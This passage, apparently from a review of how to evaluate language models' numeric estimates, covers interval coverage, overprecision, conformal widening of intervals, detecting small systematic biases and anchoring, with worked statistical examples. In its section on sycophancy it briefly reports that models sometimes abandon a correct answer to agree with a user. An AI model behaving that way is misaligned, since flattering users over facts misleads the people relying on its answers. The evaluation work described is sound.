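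Mistaken units are another possible cause, since writers express large quantities in thousands, millions or billions. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.3 on the benchmark's main score, an interval score on the log scale where lower is better, which suggests that some misses were enormous. An honest forecaster with bell-curve beliefs would average 7.3 only if one standard deviation of its uncertainty meant a factor of about six, which is a lot for a question like the yearly shortfall in silver. But one interval that misses by a factor of 1,000 adds a penalty of 138. If 2% of GPT-5.4's intervals missed by that much, they would account for 2.8 of its 7.3 points. Someone with the individual answers could check this by counting how many were off by a factor close to 1,000 or 1,000,000.

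### When the requested probability makes no difference

A model's 99% intervals should be much wider than its 60% intervals, but with small models from 2024 and 2025 they often weren't. Epstein and colleagues took their order-of-magnitude questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and used 500 to fit corrections and 500 for testing. Averaged over their main models, 99% intervals contained the reference value only about 65% of the time. Coverage was roughly the same whether they asked for 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% intervals.

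Wrong answers in the key can't be the main cause of this plateau. They could produce one, because even a sensible wide interval would miss them, but intervals built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities covered 90% of the same answers at the 99% level.

Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, found the same lack of response with more questions. They took questions with numeric answers from financial, medical and general-knowledge benchmarks, almost 7,000 in all, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini for ranges at five levels. GPT-4o-mini's coverage with a plain prompt was:

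| Questions | 60% requested | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 17% | 16% | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Medical | 60% | 60% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| General | 69% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 67% |

A test of a model's intervals needs at least two confidence levels that are far apart. At the 60% level alone, the model would have seemed perfectly calibrated on the medical questions and too cautious on the general ones, but the 95% column shows that it was neither.

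Some of the flatness is legitimate. A model that is sure a human body cell has 46 chromosomes should answer "46 to 46" at every confidence level. But the model's 95% ranges missed 40% of the medical answers, so not all of its narrow ranges were justified. Coverage on the financial questions may be very low because the model was not given the company reports they concern. The prompt components that Bahaj and colleagues list include the question but not the report.

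Larger and more recent models do respond to the requested confidence level. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three widened their intervals as the level rose, but not by enough, and coverage fell furthest short at 95%.

### The truncated-belief explanation

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model reaches a sensible overall belief about a quantity but sees only a slice of it each time it answers. They call this a "perception tunnel". Suppose the slice holds a share $\beta$ of the belief's probability and starts at a random place. The model then reports the interval that would be right if the slice were the whole belief. If the full belief is calibrated, a requested level of $1-\alpha$ gives a coverage of

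$$\beta\,(1-\alpha).$$

With $\beta = 0.65$, coverage would be 59% at the 90% level, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%. GPT-4o-mini's observed coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%, each with a standard error of about two points, so the fit is reasonable. But the data would fit equally well if the model gave the same range whatever level the prompt named.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can distinguish between the two explanations. Under the tunnel theory, the slice moves each time, so the model's intervals should vary noticeably. Epstein and colleagues didn't run this test, but they prove that an evaluator could recover the correct bounds if the theory holds. For a 90% interval, the evaluator would collect many stated intervals, then take the value that 5% of the lower bounds fall below and the value that 5% of the upper bounds exceed.

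The data from Bahaj and colleagues allow a rough version of it, because they also tested GPT-4o-mini and asked every question several times. They merged three intervals for each question into one that runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. According to the tunnel theory, merging three intervals should raise coverage by $(1-\beta)/2$ on average. These are the predictions and results at the 95% level:

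| Questions | One interval | Three merged, predicted | Three merged, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 21% | 60% | 36% |
| Medical | 60% | 79% | 71% |
| General | 67% | 82% | 76% |

Merging helped less than predicted on all three sets, so the intervals varied less than the theory requires. The theory could still hold if the model's full belief is itself wrong on many questions, but then the missing slices would explain only part of the overconfidence, and sampling many answers wouldn't recover correct bounds.

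### Widening the intervals afterwards

Epstein and colleagues also corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, a method that uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the intervals need to be. They added the same number of powers of ten to both ends of every interval from a given model at a given level. Coverage on the test questions then came close to the requested levels. The interval scores, averaged over three models, also improved:

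| Nominal level | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The corrected 99% intervals, however, are not very useful. Their score of 118.8 is in powers of ten, so if half of it comes from width, the average interval spans about 60 powers of ten. For the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, about $10^{13}$, that could mean a range from $10^{-17}$ to $10^{43}$. A few questions with huge errors determine how much every interval has to widen, even on questions the model answers well. An honest forecaster with normally distributed beliefs would score only 40% worse at 99% than at 90%, but the corrected intervals score more than five times worse.

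The table of scores is the best source for this study's figures. The abstract gives the improvement as 54%, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini at the 99% level, not the average. The text names Grok-3-mini as one of the models, but the table lists the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast.

### Estimates of unpublished statistics

To limit how much models could rely on memory, Renda and colleagues used the 178 unpublished statistics described earlier, which they computed from Glassdoor job advertisements, PitchBook company data and the US health survey NHANES. They defined each subgroup by up to three random conditions, and each added condition had to shift the average by at least 5%.

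The researchers asked each model for full distributions and divided its CRPS by that of a simple alternative, which uses five real records from a subgroup to estimate that subgroup's average. A ratio below 1 means that the model's distribution scored better than the five-record estimate.

| Model | Jobs | Health | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
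| Qwen3-235B | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.56 | 2.76 | 1.13 |

Only one of the fifteen ratios is below 1. The ratios depend on the data as much as on the models. If salaries within a subgroup are similar, five job advertisements already give a good average, and a model has little chance of beating it. Company funding is so uneven that a few records can be badly misleading. For the company statistics, o4-mini's central estimate was more accurate than the sample average about half the time, whether the sample had 5 records or 30. For jobs, it was more accurate 37% of the time with 5 records and 9% with 30.

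On the health data, o4-mini beat the five-record estimate on 74% of the statistics but had a worse average CRPS, because it was usually a little better and occasionally much worse. An evaluator therefore shouldn't rely on success rates alone. Averaging raw scores gives the most weight to statistics with large values, which may be why the company ratios hardly differ between models.

A model's estimate can be useful even when it is worse than a small sample. When Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's distribution with 30 company records, the result was more accurate than the records alone for 82% of the statistics. For the health statistics, the same combination was more accurate only half the time.

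The models' distributions were too narrow for the health and company statistics and too wide for jobs. Those for companies were the furthest off. With calibrated bell curves, 80% of the reference values should lie within 1.3 standard deviations of the centre, but even the best models needed 2.5 to 3 to cover 80% of the company statistics, so their stated spreads were about half as wide as they should have been, or less. The models also tended to guess too high, so adjusting the spreads alone would not have fixed the distributions.

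### The same data with a different prompt

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found much worse coverage with newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked 400 questions about statistics from four sources, including Glassdoor and NHANES, which the older study also used. The models' 95% intervals contained between 9% and 44% of the reference values, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. In the older study, the best models' ranges of plus or minus two standard deviations, which should also contain about 95% of the values, contained at least 80% for jobs and health.

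The wording of the request may explain much of this difference. One of Hobor and colleagues' questions asks for the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness and "a 95% confidence interval". In a survey report, that phrase refers to the error from questioning a sample instead of everyone. A survey of 5,000 people that found 40% would report about 39% to 41%. A model that tried to reproduce the survey's interval would state a very narrow range, even if it had only a vague idea of the percentage. Renda and colleagues instead told their models to describe their own uncertainty about the population figure.

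The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is not conclusive. Asking the same models the same questions in both wordings could settle the matter. Inaccurate estimates also contributed to the low coverage. When models estimated health percentages, their median answer was 18%, while the median reference value was 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose coverage was 9.5%, had a median error of about 90%.

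Hobor and colleagues write that intervals had to become two to five times wider to reach 95% coverage. But their formula places each end of the interval two to five original widths from the estimate, which makes the interval four to ten times as wide.

### Whether wider ranges mean larger errors

A model's ranges could be useful even if they were all too narrow, as long as the wider ones went with larger errors. A reader could then check the numbers with wide ranges and trust the rest. Renda and colleagues found that larger stated uncertainty went with larger errors for the health statistics, but not reliably for jobs or companies.

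Qin and Andriushchenko report a more encouraging result. They divided each interval's width and the error of its midpoint by the reference value, and found that relative width and relative error rose together for every model. But dividing both by the same value can produce a link where none exists. For example, a model might give the range 80 to 120 for two questions whose reference values are 100 and 20. The relative width is then 40% for the first question and 200% for the second, and the relative error is 0% and 400%. The larger relative width goes with the larger relative error, although the model gave the same range both times. Comparing widths and errors on the log scale would avoid this problem.

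Two other tests that score uncertainty are less informative. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 7B on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but only 20 to 81 of the questions for each model asked for a quantity. The models didn't state ranges, and most gave unusable answers when asked how confident they were, so the researchers used a fixed formula to convert the models' token probabilities into a standard deviation. The resulting CRPS is always within 0.03 of the absolute error, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it mostly measures how far off the point answers were.

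In *FinBench*, Ghosh and Devarakonda (2026) asked six models for 80% intervals on the day's movement of three share prices. Their pilot, which they describe as a check of their software, has 33 forecasts from a single trading day. They report coverages of 81% to 83% for models with three, six or nine forecasts each. But three forecasts can only give a coverage of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and neither six nor nine can give 81% or 82%. The figures therefore can't all be the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals, and they aren't evidence that models are well calibrated.

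### How people do on the same task

Psychologists call being too sure of one's estimates *overprecision*. They measure it much as these tests do, by asking people for ranges and counting how many contain the true value. According to Bahaj and colleagues, it is the most robust form of human overconfidence. Studies disagree about whether people overrate their own performance or their standing relative to others, but they consistently find overprecision.

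In an experiment Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa published in 1982, people gave 98% ranges for general-knowledge quantities, and the ranges contained about 57% of the true values. That coverage is somewhat worse than the 65% that Epstein and colleagues found for small models' 99% intervals. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, and coverage depends heavily on their difficulty. None of the researchers who tested language models' ranges also tested people on the same questions, so we can't say whether models are more or less overprecise than people.

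Seeing other answers may affect people and models differently. Psychologists have found that people give better ranges after seeing other people's answers. Bahaj and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini three of its own earlier ranges, described them as answers from a group of people, and asked it to propose a better one. Its coverage fell from 60% to 51% on the medical questions and from 68% to 59% on the general ones. However, three answers from one model contain less independent information than answers from three people.

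### What prompts, reasoning and search can change

Naming the confidence level in the prompt is the most reliable improvement so far. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, it raised GPT-5.4's coverage by 7 points, about three and a half times the standard error of the difference, and cut its interval score from 11.4 to 7.3. Part of the apparent gain may come from the scoring, because the researchers graded the ranges as 90% intervals even when the prompt named no level. If GPT-5.4 was giving 80% intervals in that case, its 68% coverage was 12 points too low rather than 22.

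Results conflict on whether more reasoning effort improves models' stated ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko gave models some background on each question and varied the effort from low to high. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% to 73%, and its interval score also improved. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, with 78% coverage, and fell to 76% at high effort. Renda and colleagues found that effort, temperature and the system prompt made little difference. In Hobor and colleagues' test, models gave wider intervals at higher effort, but their coverage did not improve significantly.

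This may be because reasoning helps a model use information in the prompt but can't supply a statistic the model never learned. Missing answers also distort some comparisons. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable reply to 89% of Hobor and colleagues' questions because it used up its allowance before answering. The answers it did give were unusually accurate, probably because those questions were easy. In Bahaj and colleagues' study, asking for step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-4o-mini's coverage on general questions from 68% to 80% but made no useful difference for GPT-3.5-turbo.

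Search doesn't reliably help either. It improved forecasts most for weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. GPT-5.1's coverage was 74.6% with search, lower than at any effort level with background information alone. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, search raised Gemini 3 Pro's median error by 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 140%. The trial's reference values came from raw data and didn't appear in published sources, so a search was likely to turn up a similar figure for a different group or year.

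### Whether newer models do better

Larger models usually have better coverage than smaller ones of the same generation. In Hobor and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained 43% of the reference values, against 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. The trend over time is less clear. Qin and Andriushchenko found higher coverage in newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but GPT-5.4's coverage was only 0.7 points higher than GPT-5.1's, and its interval score was worse. In a test of stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues also found that newer models were not always better calibrated.

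Two benchmarks include models released since mid-2026. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models to forecast events in simulated worlds. One set of questions concerns interventions in Starsim, a program that simulates the spread of disease. The benchmark reports each model's "excess CRPS", with lower values better, in six settings. Averaging the six gives these results:

| OpenAI model | Excess CRPS | Google model | Excess CRPS |
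|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.64 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 0.52 | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.26 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.18 | | |

OpenAI's models improved with each release, while Google's smaller Flash models got worse on these questions. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 0.33, behind the older GPT-5.5. CRPS combines accuracy with calibration, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's stated uncertainty became more realistic.

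Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, tested models' intervals more directly, including those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In each task, a model gets an invented story and a table of artificial data, such as figures on irrigation and soil erosion. It writes code to estimate how much one thing affects another and states a 95% interval, or declines if the question can't be answered from the data. Because the artificial data rule out memorised answers, the tasks test statistical analysis instead of recall.

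The models' intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time on both the realistic exam and a harder one, and intervals were every model's weakest area. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow. These misses are the easiest to fix because the estimates don't need to change.

The newer model in each of three families nevertheless had lower numeric error. The measure below combines the errors of point answers with capped interval scores, and lower is better:

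| Older and newer model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 → 0.51 | 3.17 → 1.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 2.24 → 1.22 |
| Kimi K2.6 → Kimi K3 | 0.79 → 0.46 | 1.89 → 1.73 |

GPT-6 Astra was best at recognising which questions had an answer, but its intervals helped lower it to fourth place on the hard exam, where GLM 5.3 came first. Part of GLM 5.3's lead may come from missing answers, because Leban and colleagues calculated numeric error only from valid replies. GLM 5.3 gave valid answers to about 83 of the 93 numeric tasks, while GPT-6 Astra answered all 93.

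One good interval from a model is weak evidence that the next will be good. When Leban and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same tasks ten times, its yes-or-no decisions hardly changed, but its worst intervals were much worse than its best. An evaluator or user who asks each question only once could easily miss this variation.

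## Finding small systematic errors

Errors in the same direction don't cancel when someone adds the numbers up, so they can do damage even if each is small. They are also easy to miss. Suppose two models' percentage errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2% for model A, and a mean of +2% and a standard deviation of 1.5% for model B. The evaluator accepts any answer within 5% of the reference value.

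| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (average signed error) | 0% | +2% |
| Standard deviation of errors | 2% | 1.5% |
| Pass rate at a 5% tolerance | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Share of answers that are too high | 50% | 91% |
| Typical error of an average over 100 figures | 0.2% | 2% |

With 500 questions, the gap of 1 percentage point between the pass rates has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it could easily be due to chance. An evaluator would need about 2,500 questions to detect the gap reliably. But on the same 500 questions, model B's average signed error has a standard error of only 0.07%, so the average is 30 standard errors from zero.

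If a planner adds up 100 city budgets of similar size that come to 50 billion, model A's total will typically be off by about 100 million. Model B's will be about 1 billion too high, and including more cities won't reduce its percentage error.

### Why averaging doesn't remove a bias

The mean squared error is the square of the bias $b$ plus the variance $s^2$ of the errors around it:

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + s^2.$$

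In squared percentage points, this is 0 + 4 = 4 for model A and 4 + 2.25 = 6.25 for model B. Averaging $n$ figures with independent errors reduces only the second term, leaving $b^2 + s^2/n$. For 100 figures, the result is 0.04 for A and about 4.02 for B.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps even less than averaging over different questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* divides the variance into a part that recurs whenever a model answers the same question and a part that changes with each attempt. If an evaluator averages $N$ answers to each question, the expected squared error is

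$$b^2 + s_{\text{question}}^2 + \frac{s_{\text{attempt}}^2}{N}.$$

The researchers tested 15 open models on rough-estimation problems. For the median model, the recurring part of the error made up 91% of the variance, and averaging thirty answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. Combining different models didn't remove the bias because all 15 guessed too high on average. Their errors often spanned several powers of ten, so although the study shows how averaging affects bias, it doesn't establish how common small biases are.

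### How many questions it takes

To detect a bias $b$ when errors have a standard deviation of $s$, an evaluator needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{b}\right)^2$$

independent questions. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the bias. For a bias of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 2%, the answer is 126 questions.

| Standard deviation of errors | To detect a 0.5% bias | To detect a 1% bias | To detect a 2% bias |
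|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 126 | 32 | 8 |
| 5% | 785 | 197 | 50 |
| 10% | 3,140 | 785 | 197 |

The smallest entries should be two or three higher, because the evaluator must also estimate the standard deviation. Small biases therefore take less data to find in a model that is nearly always close than in one that makes large errors.

These figures assume independent questions. If the benchmark takes $m$ questions from each source and errors within a source have correlation $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten questions per yearbook and a correlation of 0.2, the 126 questions become about 350. Testing many topics causes false alarms, just as comparing many pairs of models does. For 20 topics, an evaluator can guard against them by dividing the 5% significance threshold by 20, but this raises the requirement from 126 to about 240 questions per topic.

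In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) measured how many graded essays it takes to detect a bias. They asked five open models to grade essays from three collections and compared the grades with those of human graders. For each combination of model, prompt and grading criterion, they started with five essays and added five at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the bias excluded zero. The median was 5 essays in two collections and 10 in the third, but one combination needed 1,460. In two of the 200 combinations, the interval never excluded zero.

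The low medians partly reflect very large biases. On essays by English learners, Llama 3.1 70B's grammar grades averaged 1.04 points below the human grades on a five-point scale. Its average absolute error was 1.06, so nearly all its errors were in the same direction. For content grades on another collection of essays, the bias was +0.18 and the average absolute error was 0.73, so many of the errors cancelled.

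The stopping rule also makes the required number of essays look too small. With five essays, the interval excludes zero whenever all five errors have the same sign, which would happen to an unbiased grader 1 time in 16. Each further check raises the risk of a false alarm, which reaches about 25% after 20 checks at the 5% level. An evaluator should therefore fix the number of questions in advance. In the case that took 1,460 essays, the model's bias was about 0.05 points. If its errors had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the formula above would give about 2,000 essays.

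### Why the other scores hide direction

A model that is 2% too high on all of 100 equally large figures has the same average absolute error and squared error as a model that is 2% too high on 50 of them and 2% too low on the rest. But the first model's total is 2% too high, while the second's is exactly right. If both models state bell curves of the same width around their answers, they also get the same CRPS, interval score and log score, because at a fixed width these scores depend only on how far the curve's centre is from the reference value. Evaluators therefore need to report the bias alongside whichever score they use.

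For large errors, the measured bias also depends on the scale. If a model's uncertainty is lognormal with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, and it always reports its median, its average log error is zero. Its average percentage error is +13%, because percentage error gives more weight to overestimates. But the total of its answers to questions of similar size will be about 12% too low, because the median of a lognormal distribution is below its mean. Log error is the best test of whether a model's answers tend to be proportionally too high or too low, but a user who needs totals should check the bias of the totals. For errors of around 2%, the scales give practically the same result.

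An overall bias of zero can hide opposite biases in two groups. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, show what this does to later research. Their example uses simulated survey answers, but the algebra applies to any numbers that a model supplies. Let $Z$ be 1 for one group and 0 for the other, with half the data in each, and let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error. The errors average $+\delta/2$ in the first group and $-\delta/2$ in the second, so the overall bias is zero. A researcher who regresses the model's figures on $Z$ to estimate the true difference $\beta$ between the groups will, with enough data, get

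$$\tilde\beta = \beta + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

The variance of $Z$ is $\tfrac14$. The covariance is

$$E[Z\varepsilon]-E[Z]\,E[\varepsilon] = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{\delta}{2}-\tfrac12\cdot 0 = \tfrac{\delta}{4},$$

so $\tilde\beta = \beta+\delta$. The full difference between the two groups' biases ends up in the result.

For instance, a model's figures for school spending might be 1% too high for city districts and 1% too low for rural ones. A researcher who relied on them would find a 2% gap even if none existed. If spending varies between districts by about 10%, a comparison of 100 districts of each kind has a standard error of 1.4%, and the researcher would probably dismiss the gap as noise. With 2,000 of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.3%, and the false gap would look statistically significant.

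High accuracy doesn't prevent bias. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of texts correctly, but a regression on those labels was off by about 30%, and the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Evaluations should therefore report bias by topic and by any group that users are likely to compare, such as regions, income levels or years. WorldBench's regional gaps in absolute error don't show whether the models' figures for poorer regions were too high or too low.

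### Would a tighter tolerance do as well?

Defenders of right-or-wrong marking could reply that a 5% tolerance was too loose. At a tolerance of 1%, model A passes 38% of the questions and model B only 23%, and 500 questions are enough to separate them clearly. A tighter tolerance is enough if the evaluator only wants to know which of these two models is better.

But it doesn't show what is wrong with model B. An unbiased model whose errors have a standard deviation of 3.4% would also pass 23% of the questions, but its average over 100 figures would typically be off by only 0.34%, compared with 2% for B. Adding a second tolerance of 5% would distinguish the two models, because the unbiased one would pass only 86% of the questions. However, no number of tolerances can show whether B's answers are too high or too low, because a pass depends only on the size of the error.

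Errors in the reference values also matter more when the tolerance is tight. If the reference values contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1%, a perfect model would pass only 68% of the questions at a 1% tolerance. The same random errors mostly cancel in an average of signed errors. Biased reference values, such as those in an answer key that always rounds down, distort the results of both methods.

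Evaluators who prefer pass rates can get part of the benefit by noting whether each failed answer was too high or too low. At a 5% tolerance, Model B would fail about 11 of the 500 questions, almost always because its answer was too high. If an unbiased model failed 11 questions, the chance that all 11 errors were on the same side would be about 1 in 1,000. However, a model with a bias of 1% and a standard deviation of 1% would almost never fail, so there would be no failures to examine.

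*The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) describes a real case in which a pass rate didn't show the direction of the errors. GPT-4.1 read about 10,000 comments by baseball fans and predicted how each fan had rated the day out of ten. Its predictions were within one point 67% of the time, but 86% of the large errors were underestimates. The researchers, who work for a company that sells this kind of analysis, suggest that fans write about queues and parking but rate the day by how much they enjoyed it. If so, the information the model needed wasn't in the text, which is a different problem from misremembering a fact.

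### Do models' factual numbers drift?

The numbers that models recall may have a small bias that scoring with a tolerance would hide, but none of the studies below demonstrates one. Current models make errors mostly in one direction when they estimate a quantity they don't know. Older and smaller models have done so in arithmetic or after reading a misleading number.

*Same Place, Different Answer* (Shah, Joshi and Joshi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about current models. The US census divides counties into tracts, and tracts into block groups. Some tracts contain only one block group, so the tract and the block group cover the same land and people. The researchers asked three OpenAI models for the populations of 60 such areas in Cook County, Illinois, once as a tract and once as a block group. The answers for block groups were lower than those for tracts by a median of 17% for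 GPT-6.1 Sol, 27% for GPT-6 Luna and 29% for GPT-5.4.

Compared with the exact census counts, the first two models' answers were about right for tracts and too low for block groups, while GPT-5.4's were about right for block groups and too high for tracts. GPT-6.1 Sol's median answer for block groups was 1,228, close to the median of all block groups in the county (1,218) but well below the median of the areas it was asked about (1,526). The term "block group" apparently pulled its answers towards the size of a typical block group. All three models gave the county's exact population, but almost none of their answers for the small areas matched a published count, so they were estimating those figures rather than recalling them.

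A model that is unsure can reasonably draw its answers towards a typical value (see the discussion of the forecaster's dilemma), but those answers can add up to a biased total. In tracts with six or seven block groups, the models' answers for the block groups added up to 24% to 44% more than their answers for the whole tract. An evaluator can run this check without any reference values, because the parts have to add up to the whole. In a smaller test that also included Grok 4.7, Shah and colleagues used the models' income estimates to list the ten poorest of 29 tracts. One of the ten changed depending on whether the estimates were for tracts or block groups, although census figures produce the same list either way.

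**Outdated values.** A model that recalls last year's figure will give too low an answer for anything that grows. If a benefit rises by 4% a year, last year's amount is 3.8% below the current one and counts as correct under a 5% tolerance. The *norregel* benchmark (Nicolaysen, 2026) tested for outdated values in October 2026 by asking models for amounts, percentages and age limits that applied under Norwegian law on stated dates. It has 880 questions in its main set and requires an exact match. It also stores each rule's earlier values, so a program can separate outdated answers from other wrong ones.

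Claude Opus 5.5 gave the correct value 46.7% of the time and an outdated one 6.5% of the time, and the median outdated answer was one year old. If every outdated answer were for an amount that rises by 4% a year, these errors would lower the model's average answer by only about 0.25%. Another 46.4% of its answers were wrong in other ways, mostly values that appeared nowhere in the rule's recorded history. The results classify answers without giving their signed errors, so they don't show whether this much larger group leaned high or low.

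Nicolaysen also tested whether models give outdated values more often for rules that changed after their training data ended. In a second run with other models, the share of outdated answers was 17.8 percentage points higher for such rules. But these rules had more earlier values on record, so a random guess was more likely to match one of them. When Nicolaysen counted an answer as outdated only if it matched the most recent different value, the difference fell to 3.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.6 to 12.7. He therefore doesn't consider the effect robust.

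The Nigerian results from Afolabi and colleagues don't suggest a lag either, since old census figures were as hard for models as new survey figures. But these results are also pass rates, so they can't rule out a small lag.

Rounding to the nearest convenient number causes little bias, because it moves some answers up and others down, but always rounding down makes answers too low on average. If a model kept only the first two significant figures, so that 2,187,000 became 2.1 million, its answers would be about 2% too low on average for quantities spread evenly on the log scale, but 92% of them would still pass a 5% tolerance.

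Whether models round depends on the task. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that 89% to 100% of the percentages in models' investment advice were multiples of 5 when the models couldn't search the web. But *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions avoid round numbers when asked to pick any number they like. These tasks have no true values, so the results don't show a bias in models' factual claims.

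A preference for small digits could also pull answers down. In many collections of real numbers, 1 is the first digit about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5%, a pattern called Benford's law. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in a large collection of training text. When they gave six open models arithmetic and number-sequence problems whose answers contained all ten digits equally often, the models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral 7B's wrong answers, the first incorrect digit was even more likely to be small, and its distribution closely followed Benford's law.

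If true first digits were evenly spread from 1 to 9 and a model's wrong ones followed Benford's law, about 70% of the wrong digits would be too low. But populations, prices and exports often follow Benford's law too, so a model that guessed their first digits from the same distribution would be too high as often as too low. The digit preference that causes a bias in Shao and colleagues' balanced test might therefore cause no bias in factual questions.

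**A number in the prompt.** *Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand, even an irrelevant one. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studied it in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025. In one type of question, the model had to decide, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then state how many it has. Depending on the model, between 22% and 61% of the questions showed anchoring, and the lowest shares came from reasoning models.

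Those shares cover only large shifts. For questions like the one about fjords, Huang and colleagues counted anchoring only if the median answer moved by more than 40% of the distance between a low and a high anchor. A shift of 2% would usually count as no anchoring, just as an answer 2% too high counts as right under a 5% tolerance.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) used a signed measure and newer models. Each of 50 factual questions came with a number that was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, which the prompt attributed to a random-number generator. An index of 0 means the number had no effect on the answers, and 1 means the answers moved as far as the number did. Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, so its answers after the high number were more than twice its answers after the low one. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small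 average shifts.

A small index can still matter. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.039, meaning its answers were about 3% higher after the high number than after the low one. With 50 questions, Jhang couldn't distinguish this from zero, and he had set the smallest effect of interest at 0.10, or about 8%. GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers, which left less room for anchoring than there would be with obscure statistics.

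Models sometimes change a correct answer to agree with a user, which is called *sycophancy*. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) points out that a model may also switch to an uncertain answer without adopting the user's belief. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a study of statistical reports, used a second model to label whether pressure from a user changed the factual claims or only the tone. Such labels can record that a claim changed, but not how much a number changed.

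Any figure in the prompt might attract the model's answer, so an evaluator has to separate this anchoring from agreement with the user. *BASIL* (2025) has a suitable design for stated probabilities, asking each question first without an opinion, then with a belief attributed to a third party, and then with the same belief attributed to the user. For numbers, the second prompt could say that a colleague expects 110, and the third that the user does. If the reference value is 100 and the model answers 100, 101 and 103, all three answers pass a 5% tolerance, but the signed differences show a 1% effect from seeing the figure and an additional 2% effect from the user's endorsement.

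## Using the scores to correct and train models

If a model's 80% intervals contain only half the reference values, an evaluator can widen its future intervals or train it to state better ones. Widening the intervals takes only a set of questions with known answers and works with any model. Training requires access to the model's weights, but it can teach the model which of its answers need wide intervals.

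### Widening intervals step by step

The conformal correction described earlier is known as *split conformal prediction*. Suppose an evaluator holds out questions about the unemployment rates of nine countries and asks a model for 80% intervals:

| Country | Interval (%) | Reference value (%) | Distance outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 to 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 7.0 to 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 |
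| D | 10.0 to 12.0 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| E | 5.5 to 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| F | 3.0 to 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| G | 20.0 to 24.0 | 27.0 | 3.0 |
| H | 6.0 to 8.0 | 6.3 | −0.3 |
| I | 12.0 to 15.0 | 15.8 | 0.8 |

The last column is $\max(l-y,\;y-u)$, which is negative when the reference value lies inside the interval. Only four of the nine do. The evaluator then follows the recipe that Epstein and colleagues used for their order-of-magnitude questions:

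1. Sort the $n$ distances from smallest to largest.
2. Calculate $k = \lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, which is 0.8 × 10 = 8 here, and take the eighth-smallest distance, 1.2.
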